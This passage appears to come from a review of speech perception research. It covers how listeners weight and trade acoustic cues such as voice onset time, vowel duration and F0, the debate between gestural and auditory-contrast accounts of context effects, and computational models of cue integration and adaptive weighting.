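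Listeners use this difference, as the experiment with *cup* and *cub* showed, but other cues can override it. If the vocal folds audibly vibrate during the final consonant, English speakers hear a voiced consonant regardless of the timing. They also compensate for speaking rate, an effect that Steffman and Jun (2021) call well established. Since the ratio of closure to vowel is unreliable, listeners presumably judge rate partly from other information, such as the rest of the sentence.

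Estonian relies more on duration ratios. Two-syllable words fall into three classes, called quantities, which can distinguish words with the same consonants and vowels. In Lehiste's recordings, the first and second syllables averaged 106 and 151 milliseconds in the first quantity, 295 and 187 in the second, and 435 and 195 in the third. She simplified these to ratios of 2:3, 3:2 and 2:1.

Lehiste and Robert Fox tested whether people can hear such ratios in pairs of noise bursts. They played two pairs in a row to 28 English speakers and 28 Estonian speakers, who said whether the two pairs had the same ratio. When the pairs had the same total length, English speakers judged 3:2 and 2:1 to be the same on about 90 per cent of trials, almost as often as for two identical ratios. They confused 2:3 with 3:2 on only 15 to 33 per cent of trials. Estonian speakers also failed to distinguish 3:2 from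 2:1, although their language has words that differ in this way.

Noise bursts are very unlike words, and listeners may do better when they have a familiar word to compare. Still, the result agrees with work by the Estonian phonetician Arvo Eek, who could turn the first quantity into the second by changing duration alone but found that listeners needed further cues, with F0 an important one, to hear the third. A difference in duration that speakers regularly produce may be of little use to listeners until a second cue supports it.

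### F0

F0 has at least as many uses as vowel duration. It helps distinguish p from b and is a strong cue to stress. Speakers also raise it at the end of many questions. In Mandarin, the pitch pattern of a syllable can distinguish one word from another. A later section describes a test of these tones on a speech network.

F0 also depends on who is talking. In *Bears don't always mess with beers*, Murphy, Nozari and Holt (2025) edited a woman's recordings of *beer* and *pier* so that F0 began at either 230 hertz (low) or 310 hertz (high). The low onset favoured b, even though it was almost twice the F0 of Fry's synthetic voice. A listener who treated 230 hertz as high for every talker would therefore misjudge this woman's consonants.

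Speakers also tend to use a higher F0 for vowels made with the tongue high in the mouth, such as the one in *feast*, than for vowels made with the tongue low. Participants in Murphy and colleagues' experiment had a higher F0 when they repeated *beer* and *pier* than when they repeated *bear* and *pear*.

Silverman (1987) tested whether people allow for the vowel's effect on pitch when they judge intonation. Listeners heard sentences such as "They only feast before fasting", spoken with a British accent and with a pitch peak on each of the two contrasting words. One peak stayed fixed while the other varied in seven steps, and listeners said which was more prominent. For the two to seem equal, the peak on the vowel of *feast* had to have a higher F0 than the one on the vowel of *fast*. Listeners seem to discount the part of the pitch that comes from the vowel and judge the intonation by what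 remains. The vowel and the pitch occur together, so the context that matters for a cue can be simultaneous with it.

### One sound, different neighbours

Mann (1980) showed that one consonant can change how listeners identify the next. She synthesised a series of syllables from "da" to "ga" by lowering the starting frequency of the third formant (F3), the third-lowest resonance of the vocal tract, from 2,690 to 2,104 hertz. Before each syllable she placed a natural recording of "al" or "ar". F3 ends high in "al" (about 2,700 hertz in these recordings) and low in "ar" (about 1,700). Listeners identified more of the series as "ga" after "al" than after "ar", but "ga" answers were no rarer after "ar" than with no preceding syllable.

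Kingston, Kawahara and colleagues (2014), in *Context effects as auditory contrast*, repeated the experiment but also varied the first syllable, in seven steps from "al" to "ar". Twenty-three listeners heard nearly all of the 49 combinations 24 times each and identified both consonants. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers. In that model, a consonant halfway between d and g had a 77 per cent chance of being heard as g after the clearest "al" and a 67 per cent chance after the clearest "ar". Changing the consonant itself from the clearest d to the clearest g raised that chance from 3 per cent to more than 99. The neighbouring sound therefore affects what listeners hear much less than the direct cue does, and it matters mainly when the direct cue is unclear.

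The sound that follows a cue can also change how people hear it. Mann and Repp (1980) ran the experiment behind Repp's example of the hiss that sounds more like s before the vowel of *hoot* than before the vowel of *heat*. Liberman and two colleagues found a larger effect of this kind in 1952, when they put the same short burst of noise, by itself neither a p nor a k, in front of different vowels. As Stilp recounts, people heard a p before the vowels of *heat* and *hoot* and a k before the vowel of *hot*.

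Miller and Liberman (1979) found a similar effect of later sounds in a study of speaking rate. The formants change quickly at the start of "ba" and more slowly at the start of "wa", so a long transition favours w. When the experimenters lengthened the vowel that followed, listeners needed a longer transition before they heard "wa". This may be because a long vowel suggests slow speech, in which even a b has a fairly long transition, although shortening a syllable by cutting its vowel changes more than its apparent rate. Adding the transitions of a final d also lengthened the syllable, but it made listeners hear "wa" at shorter transitions, presumably because a syllable with three sounds implies quicker speech than one of the same length with two.

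A whole sentence can have a similar effect. Ladefoged and Broadbent (1957) played "Please say what this word is" before a test word and shifted the first formant throughout the sentence. Raising it made listeners more likely to hear *bit*, which has a lower first formant than *bet*, and lowering it made them more likely to hear *bet*. Stilp's review lists many later versions of this experiment, in which the context was a different talker, a filtered sentence or a series of tones.

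### Movements of the mouth or auditory contrast

The psychologist Carol Fowler explains such effects by coarticulation, the overlap between a speaker's movements for neighbouring sounds. The tongue tip is forward for the l of "al", and some of that movement carries over into the next consonant, so a g there is further forward than usual and has a higher F3. On her account, listeners perceive the movements that produced the sound, so after "al" they attribute part of a high F3 to the l and hear g. After "ar" they attribute part of a low F3 to the r and hear d.

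Lotto, Holt, Kingston and others prefer an explanation based on general auditory processing. A sound with strong high-frequency energy makes the next sound seem lower, much as a white surface makes a grey patch beside it look darker. The high F3 of "al" therefore makes the next consonant's F3 seem lower, and the consonant sounds more like g. Both accounts predict Mann's result, so the debate has focused on cases where only one of the two proposed causes is present.

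Lotto, Kluender and Holt (1997) trained Japanese quail to respond to d and g and found the same shift after "al" and "ar". Quail cannot make these sounds and have no experience of overlapping tongue movements. In 1998, Lotto and Kluender replaced "al" and "ar" with pure tones at the frequencies where F3 had ended, and human listeners still heard more "da" after the low tone than after the high one. Fowler and two colleagues later obtained the same effect with tones. These results are strong evidence that a shift can occur without knowledge of speech production, but they don't show how much of the shift in ordinary speech has the same cause.

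Kingston and colleagues tried to settle this by testing discrimination, as Kingston had done for pairs of cues. Context might change how low F3 must be before a listener answers "ga", or it might change how low F3 sounds. Only a change in how F3 sounds should affect d′, which measures how well people tell two sounds apart.

Thirty-four listeners heard two pairs of sounds per trial, one with the same sound twice and one with two different sounds, and said which pair was different. The different sounds were either *alga* and *arda* or *alda* and *arga*, and the physical differences were equally large in both cases. In *alga* and *arda*, each consonant differs from its neighbour, with a high F3 before a low one or a low F3 before a high one. In *alda* and *arga*, each consonant resembles its neighbour. Listeners did better with *alga* and *arda*, as the contrast account predicts. The result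 was the same in a further experiment that used pure tones in place of "al" and "ar".

The researchers concluded that this rules out Fowler's account, because listeners who recovered the true movements would have no reason to exaggerate the sounds. This conclusion assumes that compensation changes the standard listeners use to choose an answer. Suppose instead that they correct the value of F3 itself, subtracting 100 hertz after l and adding 100 after r. If the d starts at 2,500 hertz and the g at 2,300, the corrected values are 2,200 for *alga* and 2,600 for *arda*, a difference of 400 hertz. The corrected values for *alda* and *arga* are both 2,400. This correction would also make *alga* and *arda* easier to tell apart, without any auditory contrast. The experiment with tones is harder to explain this way, because a tone involves no tongue movement for listeners to correct for.

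Fowler's main objection to contrast is that context can also affect sounds that come before it or at the same time. One proposed mechanism for contrast is neural adaptation, in which nerve cells that have just responded to a frequency respond less to it for a while. Adaptation can explain why "al" affects the next consonant, but not why the vowel of *hoot* affects the hiss before it. It also can't explain Silverman's result, in which pitch and vowel were simultaneous. An account based on overlapping speech movements explains all three results with one principle.

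Fowler also removed the context altogether. She made three series from "da" to "ga" out of natural recordings of syllables originally spoken after "a", "al" or "ar". She then played them without the first syllable. The answers still showed compensation for the missing l or r, so they cannot have resulted from contrast with it. However, syllables from different recordings differ in many ways, one of which could have shifted the answers. In a second experiment, she put the syllables back after an ambiguous sound between "al" and "ar". Those with traces of an l made listeners hear l more often, the opposite of what contrast would produce. When pure tones replaced the first syllable, the same recordings had a contrastive effect on how listeners heard the tones.

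Kingston and colleagues, by contrast, found that listeners identified l and r the same way whether the following consonant was closer to d or g. However, their synthetic syllables lacked the natural traces of a preceding l or r, which Fowler's listeners may have been using.

Tamil consonants can also help separate the accounts, because their F3 and tongue position are not paired as they are in English l and r. Viswanathan and colleagues (2010) found that whether listeners heard "da" or "ga" after a Tamil consonant varied with that consonant's tongue position. Kingston and colleagues have since proposed an acoustic explanation for this result too.

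Some findings are hard to explain with a simple version of either theory. Stilp describes an experiment by Wade and Holt in which a tone replaced part of the vowel after a consonant that was ambiguous between d and g. When a high tone came immediately after the consonant's formant transitions, listeners heard the consonant with the higher F3, the reverse of a contrast effect. When the tone began 40 milliseconds later, the effect became contrastive. Rysling, Jesse and Kingston (2019) also found contrast when the context came first and the reverse when it came second, and suggested that the direction depends on whether the two sounds join smoothly.

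Stilp judges that general auditory mechanisms are the simpler explanation across species and types of sound. That seems right for the experiments with tones and quail, and probably for a good part of Mann's effect. But contrast doesn't explain how listeners hear syllables cut from their context, or how they judge a pitch peak against the vowel that carries it. In those cases, listeners need some knowledge of what usually occurs together. This might be knowledge of speech movements, as Fowler thinks, or of statistical regularities in sound. The next section describes models that reproduce compensation using only statistical regularities.

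### How weights change with the input

If listeners rely on statistical regularities, changing those regularities should change how they use a cue. One such regularity is how much the cue varies within each category. Suppose the VOTs of b and p each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ, and their averages are *D* milliseconds apart. For an ideal listener, each extra millisecond of VOT raises the log-odds of p (the logarithm of the probability of p divided by the probability of b) by *D*/σ². With averages 50 milliseconds apart and a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, the increase is 0.5 per millisecond. Doubling the standard deviation reduces the increase to 0.125, so the change from b to p along a series of sounds should be four times as gradual.

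Clayards and colleagues (2008) played two groups of listeners words such as *beach* and *peach*. The average voice onset times (VOTs) of the b and p words were the same for both groups, but one group heard VOTs that varied more widely around those averages. That group switched more gradually from hearing b to hearing p as VOT increased. The listeners had learned how much to rely on VOT, rather than a new category or boundary.

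Idemaru and Holt (2011) reversed the usual link between a long VOT and a high F0 in a set of *beer* and *pier* recordings, which created a slight artificial accent. VOT still identified each word, but F0 now suggested the other one. Occasional test words with an ambiguous VOT showed how much listeners relied on F0. They used it readily while the recordings followed the English pattern, and much less once the pattern was reversed. A fixed set of cue weights cannot explain this change, because the test words were the same throughout.

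*Statistical learning across passive listening adjusts perceptual weights of speech input dimensions* (Hodson, Shinn-Cunningham and Holt, 2023) found that listeners can learn from accented words without making any decisions about them. Murphy and colleagues used the same passive method to study how far the learning spreads. On each trial, participants heard eight clear words over about five seconds, then decided whether a test word was *beer* or *pier*. Each condition had 30 trials with the English pattern followed by 30 with the reversed one. In each set, 24 test words had an ambiguous VOT of 25 milliseconds and an F0 of either 230 or 310 hertz. The other six had a clear VOT and served only to check that people were doing the task. The analysis included 92 people.

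When the eight words were *beer* and *pier*, reversing the pattern reduced the effect of F0 on the ambiguous test words. The change therefore took no more than 30 trials, or 240 words. The same people took part in two other conditions with the same fixed order, where the eight words were either *bear* and *pear* or *deer* and *tear*. Their use of F0 in *beer* and *pier* did not decline significantly in either, which suggests that the reduction was not simply due to people paying less attention to F0 as they grew tired.

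The failure of learning to spread from *bear* to *beer* was surprising because it had spread in earlier experiments, where people labelled the accented words as well as the new ones. Murphy and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 87 participants. They still listened passively to *bear* and *pear*, but the test words now came from both pairs, in random order. Learning then spread to *beer* and *pier*, though the effect was smaller than for *bear* and *pear*. The researchers suggest that people may ignore words that seem irrelevant to their task.

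Listeners who heard *beer* and *pier* in an unusual accent did not apply what they learned to *deer* and *tear*, even in experiments where they labelled every word. If they had become less sensitive to F0 itself, the accent should also have affected how they heard d and t. The change seems to be in how they connect F0 to the contrast between b and p. That would let them discount F0 as a cue to that contrast in the accent and still use it for other purposes, though these experiments didn't test whether the accent affected how they heard stress or intonation.

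Wu and Holt attribute the learning to prediction error. A clear VOT activates the category p, which leads the listener to expect a high F0. When the F0 is low instead, the listener gives F0 less weight to make future errors smaller. In support of this, people who identified the clear words more accurately tended to reduce the weight of F0 more.

If that explanation is right, what listeners learn should depend on which cue they relied on to begin with. Second-language listeners provide a test of this. Schertz and colleagues (2016) played native speakers of English and Korean the same accented English stops, in which VOT and F0 conflicted. The English speakers reduced their use of F0. The Korean speakers varied, but those who relied mainly on F0 to identify the English consonants reduced their use of VOT instead.

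The accent also affected how people spoke. Murphy and colleagues' participants repeated the test word after each decision, and the F0 difference between their repetitions of test words with high and low F0 shrank after the reversed pattern. This could have been imitation. *Transfer of statistical learning from speech perception to production generalizes to reading* (2026) avoided that problem by having 33 people read words aloud after listening to *beer* and *peer*, and found that the learning still carried over into their speech. In Murphy and colleagues' second experiment, however, learning that had spread from *bear* to *beer* in perception did not affect how people said *beer*.

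Listeners can also adjust how they hear stress. In *Beating stress* (2025), people watched and heard recordings in which other information, including the timing of simple hand gestures, showed which syllable was stressed. They later heard stress differently in audio-only recordings. The adjustment extended to new words in only one of the three experiments, which is consistent with the limited generalization of learning about F0.

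### Keeping detail until the context arrives

In several of these effects, the context comes after the cue. A listener can use the next vowel to interpret an ambiguous hiss only if some trace of the hiss remains in memory when the vowel begins. But memory is limited, and according to an influential view in psycholinguistics, people categorise sounds as soon as possible and discard the acoustic detail.

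Bushong (2025), in *Strong evidence for maintenance of gradient representations during language processing*, tested this view over longer delays. Participants heard sentences such as "When the ?ent in the fender was well camouflaged, we sold the car", where the question mark stands for a sound between t and d. *Fender* suggests *dent*, while *forest*, used in other versions, suggests *tent*. This context word came either three syllables or six to nine syllables after the ambiguous word. VOT took six values from 10 to 85 milliseconds. Four experiments provided usable data from a total of 176 people.

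Both VOT and the later word affected the answers. Earlier researchers had taken this as proof that listeners keep acoustic detail, but a listener might instead settle on *dent*, forget the sound completely and sometimes switch to *tent* on hearing *forest*. Over many trials, those answers would also depend on both VOT and context. Bushong therefore wrote five strategies as equations and compared how well each predicted the answers.

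In the first strategy, called ideal integration, the listener keeps a graded impression of the sound and adds the evidence from the sound and the context, measured in log-odds. Suppose *forest* adds 1 unit of evidence for *tent*. If the sound alone gives *tent* a probability of 50 per cent, *forest* raises it to 73 per cent. If the sound alone gives 95 per cent, *forest* raises it only to 98 per cent. Context therefore seems to matter only for ambiguous sounds when the results are graphed as percentages, although it adds the same amount of evidence every time. This pattern had led earlier researchers to favour a second strategy, in which listeners keep detail only when a sound is ambiguous.

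In the third strategy, listeners answer from VOT alone. In the fourth they forget and switch, and in the fifth they rely only on context. Ideal integration gave the best predictions in all four experiments, though its advantage over keeping detail only for ambiguous sounds was clear in two experiments and slight in the other two. Forgetting and switching did badly in all four because it predicted a much weaker effect of VOT than listeners showed.

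The results are less clear for individuals. Among the 151 people whose data could support a separate analysis, ideal integration fitted 62 best and answering from VOT alone fitted 61 best. The best strategy was not reliably better than the runner-up for anyone. The good fit to the whole group could therefore come from a mixture of people, some of whom keep the detail while others commit early.

It is also somewhat unclear what listeners remember. To add the evidence from *forest*, a listener needs to remember how strongly the sound favoured t over d. They might remember the VOT itself or only how confident they were, say 70 per cent. Either would lead to the same answers in these experiments, because the later word was evidence about which word the speaker had said and did not change how to interpret VOT. The answers would differ if the later context revealed something about speaking rate,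 because only a listener who remembered the VOT could recalculate the probability for the new rate.

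## Computational models of how listeners weight and correct cues

### Trading as the addition of evidence

To build a computational model, researchers must specify every step between the sound and the listener's response. The steps for cue trading are simple. Any listener who adds up the evidence from several cues before deciding will trade one cue against another.

Suppose a listener has to choose between b and p from the VOT, *v*, and the duration of the following vowel, *d*. If the two cues vary independently within each category, the odds of p are

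[P(p) / P(b)] × [f_p(*v*) / f_b(*v*)] × [f_p(*d*) / f_b(*d*)]

The first fraction compares how common the two consonants are. Each of the others is a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable that cue value is for p and for b. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds of p = ln[P(p) / P(b)] + L(*v*) + L(*d*)

Here L is a cue's log-likelihood ratio, positive when the cue favours p and negative when it favours b. If the consonants are equally common, the first term is zero and the category boundary lies where L(*v*) + L(*d*) = 0. The cues are in a trading relation because a one-unit decrease in the vowel's L can be offset by a one-unit increase in the L for VOT.

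For a cue that follows a normal distribution in each category, with averages μ and standard deviations σ,

L(*x*) = ln(σ_b / σ_p) + (*x* − μ_b)² / 2σ_b² − (*x* − μ_p)² / 2σ_p²

The squared terms measure how far a sound is from a typical b and a typical p, relative to how much each category varies. The formula therefore works much like Repp's account, in which listeners assign a sound to the category it resembles most.

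Toscano and McMurray (2010), in *Cue Integration With Categories*, took values for these distributions from published measurements. VOT averages 0 milliseconds for b and 50 for p, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. The following vowel averages 188 milliseconds after b and 170 after p, with standard deviations of 45 and 44. On VOT alone, the boundary between b and p is at 17.4 milliseconds. A 125-millisecond vowel adds 0.48 to the log-odds of p, lowering the boundary to 16.9 milliseconds, while a 225-millisecond vowel subtracts 0.42, raising it to 17.8.

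An ideal observer would need only about 0.9 milliseconds more VOT to offset a vowel that is 100 milliseconds longer, because each millisecond of VOT near the boundary changes the log-odds by about one unit, while the whole change in vowel length changes them by 0.9. Listeners show a larger trade than this, so adding the evidence from the two cues explains why trades happen but not the size of this one.

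The formula also assumes that the cues are independent within each category. Speaking rate violates this assumption because it affects both cues. A listener who adds the two ratios would count some evidence twice.

### Where the weights come from

In Gregg Oden and Dominic Massaro's 1978 fuzzy logical model of perception, each cue value supports each category to a degree between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the support from all the cues for each category, then divides each product by the sum of the products. If a VOT supports p at 0.8 and b at 0.2, and a vowel supports p at 0.2 and b at 0.8, both products are 0.16 and the model answers "p" half the time. Multiplying support gives the same answers here as adding log-odds, so the fuzzy logical model also produces trading relations.

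The important difference is that researchers choose the support values that best reproduce listeners' answers, with a separate value for each level of each cue. In an experiment with nine VOTs and two vowel durations, they would estimate 11 values to predict 18 proportions. Toscano and McMurray object that this describes how much listeners rely on each cue without explaining why. The model also makes no prediction for a VOT between the tested ones.

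Terrance Nearey's models avoid this by estimating weights from recordings labelled with the consonant the speaker intended. But infants begin to learn the sounds of their language before they know many words, so they don't have such labels. Toscano and McMurray wanted a model that could find both the categories and the weights in unlabelled sounds.

They started from research on vision, where people combine cues to depth by giving more weight to the more reliable ones. If a cue's estimates of depth have a variance of σ², its weight is 1/σ². This doesn't work directly for speech, because VOT varies widely in English mainly as a result of having two well-separated categories. The researchers therefore defined reliability as the squared difference between the category averages divided by the product of the standard deviations:

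*w* = (μ_b − μ_p)² / (σ_b σ_p)

VOT scores 50² / (5 × 10) = 50, and vowel duration scores 18² / (45 × 44) = 0.16. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.997 and 0.003.

The model starts with 20 candidate categories, each a normal curve with its own average, standard deviation and frequency. After each sound, it adjusts the curves slightly to make that sound more probable. Only the candidate most likely to have produced the sound becomes more frequent, so most candidates drop out, usually leaving two.

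Toscano and McMurray compared two versions, running each 50 times on sounds drawn from the distributions above. The first learned two-dimensional categories over VOT and vowel duration. It found the two consonants every time and estimated their averages well, but vowel duration had no visible effect on its answers. An ideal observer would do roughly the same, since its boundary would shift by less than a millisecond, which barely shows in a test with VOT steps of 5 milliseconds.

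The second version learned categories for each cue separately. It then put both cues on a common scale, weighted them by reliability and added them, and used a third set of curves to learn b and p from the sum. It found two categories in 46 of the 50 runs. The average weights were 0.95 for VOT and 0.05 for vowel duration, and the model showed a moderate trade, similar to listeners'. With these weights, on the model's scale, lengthening the vowel by 100 milliseconds moves the boundary by about 3 milliseconds. The weights calculated directly from the data would move it by only 0.2 milliseconds, because squaring the difference between averages reduces a weak cue's weight more than an ideal observer would.

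### Why learning exaggerates a weak cue

The second version gave vowel duration more weight because it learned the categories inaccurately. It estimated the average vowel duration as 203 milliseconds for b and 154 for p, a gap of 49 milliseconds instead of 18. It also underestimated how much each category varied. These errors made vowel duration look about ten times as reliable as it was.

These errors are easy to make without labels. Two normal curves with means 18 milliseconds apart and standard deviations of about 45 milliseconds add up to a single hump. The curves the model learned add up to almost the same hump, with the same mean and nearly the same overall spread, so a learner given only vowel durations can hardly tell which pair is correct. The two-dimensional version avoided the problem because it could also use VOT to group the vowels.

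The competition between candidates then favours the exaggerated pair. Toscano and McMurray tested this with only two candidates, whose starting points they chose. If both started between the true averages, one always took over. If they started further apart than the positions the model usually learned, both always survived. Even candidates that started exactly at the true averages moved apart. This is probably because when two curves overlap almost completely, the slightly more frequent one wins most of the sounds and becomes more frequent still, leaving the other with too few sounds to survive.

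Toscano and McMurray concluded that the statistics of speech do not fully explain listeners' cue weights, and that something, possibly other than learning, must exaggerate the difference between the overlapping categories. They added that if the model could use known words to identify each sound's category, it would learn the true averages and resemble listeners less. This is awkward because real listeners do hear VOT and vowel duration together and eventually learn the words.

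Imprecise hearing could produce a similar trade without exaggeration. Suppose an ideal observer hears each VOT with a random error that has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds. Each millisecond of VOT then provides less evidence, and the same change in the vowel moves the boundary by 2.8 milliseconds, close to the 3 milliseconds produced by the learned weights. To choose between the explanations, researchers would need to know how precisely people hear VOT near the boundary.

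In another simulation, the size of a trade changed while the cue weights stayed the same. Toscano and McMurray trained the model with a third cue, loosely based on the starting frequency of the first formant, then tested it with that cue either held at an ambiguous value or changed in step with VOT. The trade between VOT and vowel duration was smaller when the third cue changed too, because it added evidence to each step of VOT. Trades may therefore be smaller in natural speech, where many cues change together, than in synthetic speech, even if listeners weight the cues in the same way. Researchers also can't infer a cue's weight from the size of a trade without knowing how the other cues varied.

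A model that learns each cue separately needs fewer parameters. Toscano and McMurray count 51 for a category defined by all 16 of Lisker's voicing cues, compared with 168 in the multidimensional version. But the smaller model gives each cue a fixed direction, so a longer vowel always counts as evidence for b. It fails when the order of the categories along a cue depends on context, as with some formant cues to where in the mouth a consonant is made. Toscano and McMurray suggested removing the effects of context from each cue before combining the cues.

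### Computing cues relative to expectations

McMurray and Jongman (2011), in *What Information Is Necessary for Speech Categorization?*, tested this idea on English fricatives, consonants such as s, sh, f and v that speakers make by forcing air through a narrow gap. Their method, computing cues relative to expectations (C-CuRE), uses a regression to predict the value of each cue from the talker and the neighbouring vowel. The model subtracts this prediction from the measured value, and a classifier identifies the consonant from the difference, called the residual. Researchers have since tried a similar subtraction of predictable content on language models, as a later section describes.

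Subtracting the talker's average makes F0 a more useful cue to voicing. In McMurray and Jongman's recordings, F0 at the start of the vowel averaged 149 hertz after voiced fricatives and 163 after voiceless ones, with standard deviations of more than 40, so an F0 of 154 hertz is weak evidence of voicing by itself. If the talker's average is 128 hertz, the residual is 154 − 128 = 26 hertz, which suggests a voiceless consonant. If the average is 190, the residual is −36 hertz, which suggests a voiced one.

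The talker accounted for 84 per cent of the variance in F0, and the identity of the fricative for only 2 per cent. After subtracting the expected value, the fricative accounts for about 15 per cent of the remaining variance. The calculation uses no information about the movements of the mouth. A high-pitched talker and a neighbouring vowel both enter it in the same way, by changing the expected value. Remembered averages alone can therefore produce the kind of compensation that Fowler attributes to perceiving movements.

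Ten women and ten men each said eight fricatives before six vowels, three times. This was designed to give 2,880 recordings, for which the researchers assembled measurements of 24 cues. Every cue varied with the fricative but also with the talker or the vowel, so none was a fixed sign of one consonant. The researchers set aside 240 recordings, and 20 listeners each identified the fricative in every one twice.

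The classifier is a logistic regression, which adds up the cues, each multiplied by a learned weight, and converts the sum to a probability for each fricative. McMurray and Jongman trained it on the consonants that the speakers intended, not on listeners' answers. They compared three sets of inputs: 13 raw cues chosen mainly because they depended little on context, all 24 raw cues, and all 24 residuals. The table shows two accuracies for each model. The lower one assumes that the model gives answers in proportion to their probabilities, and the higher one assumes that it always gives the most probable answer.

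| | Accuracy on the 240 recordings | Correlation with listeners' accuracy across talkers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 raw cues | 75–83% | 0.18 |
| 24 raw cues | 79–85% | −0.01 |
| 24 residuals | 87–93% | 0.52 |
| Listeners | 91% | |

Only the model with residuals was as accurate as listeners. Listeners did best when the fricative came before the vowel of *hoot*, and both models with raw cues showed a different pattern across vowels. The model with residuals matched the listeners' pattern across vowels and, to some extent, across talkers. This match is better evidence than the accuracy itself, because the researchers had removed the average effects of talker and vowel from the cues and had not trained the model to make human errors.

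Another 20 people heard only the fricative noise, without the vowel, and were less accurate, at 76 per cent. A model using the ten raw cues available in the noise did about as well as people and was less accurate on most of the consonants that they found difficult. McMurray and Jongman's explanation is that listeners can't easily identify the talker or the vowel from the noise, so they have little basis for compensating for either.

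### How the listener could know the context

The model requires the talker and the vowel as inputs, and McMurray and Jongman supplied the correct ones. When they supplied the wrong talker and vowel on some trials, the model remained more accurate than the one using raw cues until the error rate for these inputs reached about 30 to 35 per cent. They also tested a version that used only whether the talker was a man or a woman and roughly where in the mouth the vowel was made. This version was between 84 and 91 per cent accurate, so the model didn't need to identify individual talkers.

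This second result matters because the full model had an advantage over the listeners. It used each talker's average for every cue, calculated from well over a hundred recordings, whereas the listeners had presumably never heard these talkers before. The averages were also unusually balanced, since every talker had said every fricative equally often. In ordinary conversation, a talker's average F0 over a few sentences depends partly on which consonants they said, so subtracting it would remove some of the evidence about voicing.

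This account also risks circularity, because a listener needs the vowel to correct the cues to the fricative but could use the fricative to help identify the vowel. McMurray and Jongman suggest that listeners work out the talker, vowel and fricative together, using a partial decision about each to refine the others. The regression model doesn't include this process, so it shows that knowing the context would be enough to match listeners, but not how listeners identify that context.

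McMurray and Jongman (2015), in *What Comes After /f/?*, tested whether people use this sort of knowledge. Students heard a fricative cut from its syllable and guessed which of four vowels had followed. The 41 who heard only the sound were right 32 per cent of the time, when chance was 25 per cent. Another 43 first saw the fricative's spelling and a photograph of a face of the same sex as the talker. Neither revealed the vowel, but this group's odds of a correct answer were about 18 per cent higher in the statistical model.

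The C-CuRE account predicts this improvement, because someone who knows how a man's s usually sounds can attribute any deviation from it to the following vowel. But the face and the letter always appeared together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. Having something relevant to look at might also have kept people more attentive.

A more technical objection is that the 2011 model with residuals predicted listeners' individual answers better than the one with all the raw cues only after a correction for guessing. Without the correction it did much worse, despite being more accurate. For some recordings it gave all but one consonant almost no chance, so a single stray answer from a listener counted heavily against it. McMurray and Jongman therefore added a small probability of guessing to both models. With the best guessing rate for each, 3 per cent for the residuals and 2 per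 cent for the raw cues, the residuals gave clearly better predictions. The correction is reasonable, since people do press the wrong button.

The comparison also changes two things, because the model with residuals is given both the cues in a different form and information about the context. A more flexible classifier narrows the gap. McMurray and Jongman trained a small neural network with an intermediate layer on the raw cues, and it reached 84 to 88 per cent without information about the talker or vowel, compared with 89 to 90 per cent with residuals. A classifier may therefore be able to do some of the correction without explicit subtraction.

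In fact, the answers alone cannot show that anyone subtracts. If *w* is the weight of a cue, *x* its value and *m* the value expected from the context, the evidence for a category is

*a* + Σ*w*(*x* − *m*) = (*a* − Σ*wm*) + Σ*wx*

where *a* is a constant and Σ adds over all the cues. The left side corrects the cues and uses one boundary for every context. The right side leaves the cues alone and moves the boundary. For example, a listener could subtract 128 hertz from a talker's F0 and count anything above 7 as evidence for a voiceless consonant, or could keep the original F0 and use a boundary of 135 for this talker. Both would give the same answer every time.

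McMurray and Jongman prefer correction because it is more economical. Once a listener has corrected F0 for the talker, every decision that uses F0 can benefit, whereas a listener who moves boundaries has to learn a separate adjustment for each contrast. This is a good argument about learning, but distinguishing correction from boundary shifts directly would require evidence about the listener's internal processing.

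### Changing weights from moment to moment

The weights in all these models stay fixed after training, but listeners can change theirs within minutes. English speakers usually rely more on vowel quality than on duration to distinguish vowels such as those in *fool* and *full*. In *Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026), they also started to rely on speech rate when the researchers degraded the sound.

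A model that adds up the evidence from each cue can explain this kind of change if the listener can judge how noisy a cue is. In the example that introduced the experiment by Clayards and colleagues, each millisecond of VOT added 0.5 to the log-odds of p. Noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds would raise the variance of VOT from 100 to 500, and each millisecond would then add only 0.1. The listener would therefore rely more on other cues. It is less clear how listeners adjust to an unfamiliar accent that reverses the usual link between VOT and F0, because they have no stored statistics for it.

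Jurov, Idsardi and Feldman, in *A neural architecture for selective attention to speech features* (2023), propose that listeners have several ways of encoding the same sound and change how much they use each. Their model applies rate-distortion theory, which studies how accurately a channel of limited capacity can transmit a signal. The best channel minimizes the average error, *D*, while keeping the information it carries within its capacity, *C*. A listener with limited capacity should therefore preserve the details whose loss would increase the error most.

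In the model, an encoder network compresses the VOT and F0 into a noisy internal code. A decoder tries to reconstruct both values from the code, while a classifier uses it to choose between b and p. Training minimises the sum of three costs:

β × rate + Σω(*x* − *y*)² + classification error

The rate measures how much information the code carries, and β sets the penalty on that information. The middle term adds up the squared differences between each cue, *x*, and its reconstruction, *y*, weighted by that cue's ω. One encoder has ω at 0.999 for VOT and 0.001 for F0, so it devotes nearly all its capacity to VOT. A second encoder has these values swapped. During training, the classifier receives random mixtures of the two codes, so it learns to work with any mixture.

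Jurov and colleagues then varied how much of the code came from each encoder, without retraining anything. With 80 per cent from the VOT encoder, the model relied mainly on VOT and a little on F0, like people listening to clear speech. With 80 per cent from the F0 encoder, it relied mainly on F0, as people do when noise obscures VOT. With only one encoder, it behaved like listeners who hear an accent that puts the cues in conflict and rely on the cue they already preferred.

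This shows that a network can change its cue weights quickly while keeping what it has learned, but it explains little about why listeners weight cues as they do. The researchers set the mixture by hand, as they acknowledge, and trained the model on artificial data in which VOT and F0 were equally informative. The preference for one cue therefore came entirely from ω. A fuller model would need to use the sound or its own errors to determine which encoder to favor.

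In *Speech features are weighted by selective attention*, the same group, Jurov, Wolf and colleagues, also questioned whether long-term statistics determine the weights even in clear speech. They trained single-encoder models on the vowels of *bet* and *bat* from three collections of recorded American English. Listeners rely on the first formant much more than on duration to distinguish these vowels. Models trained without bias also preferred the first formant, but only those trained on readings from the *Wall Street Journal* came close to listeners' weights. The other two collections produced more equal weights. Setting ω to 0.9 for the first formant and 0.1 for duration made the weights similar to listeners' for all three collections.

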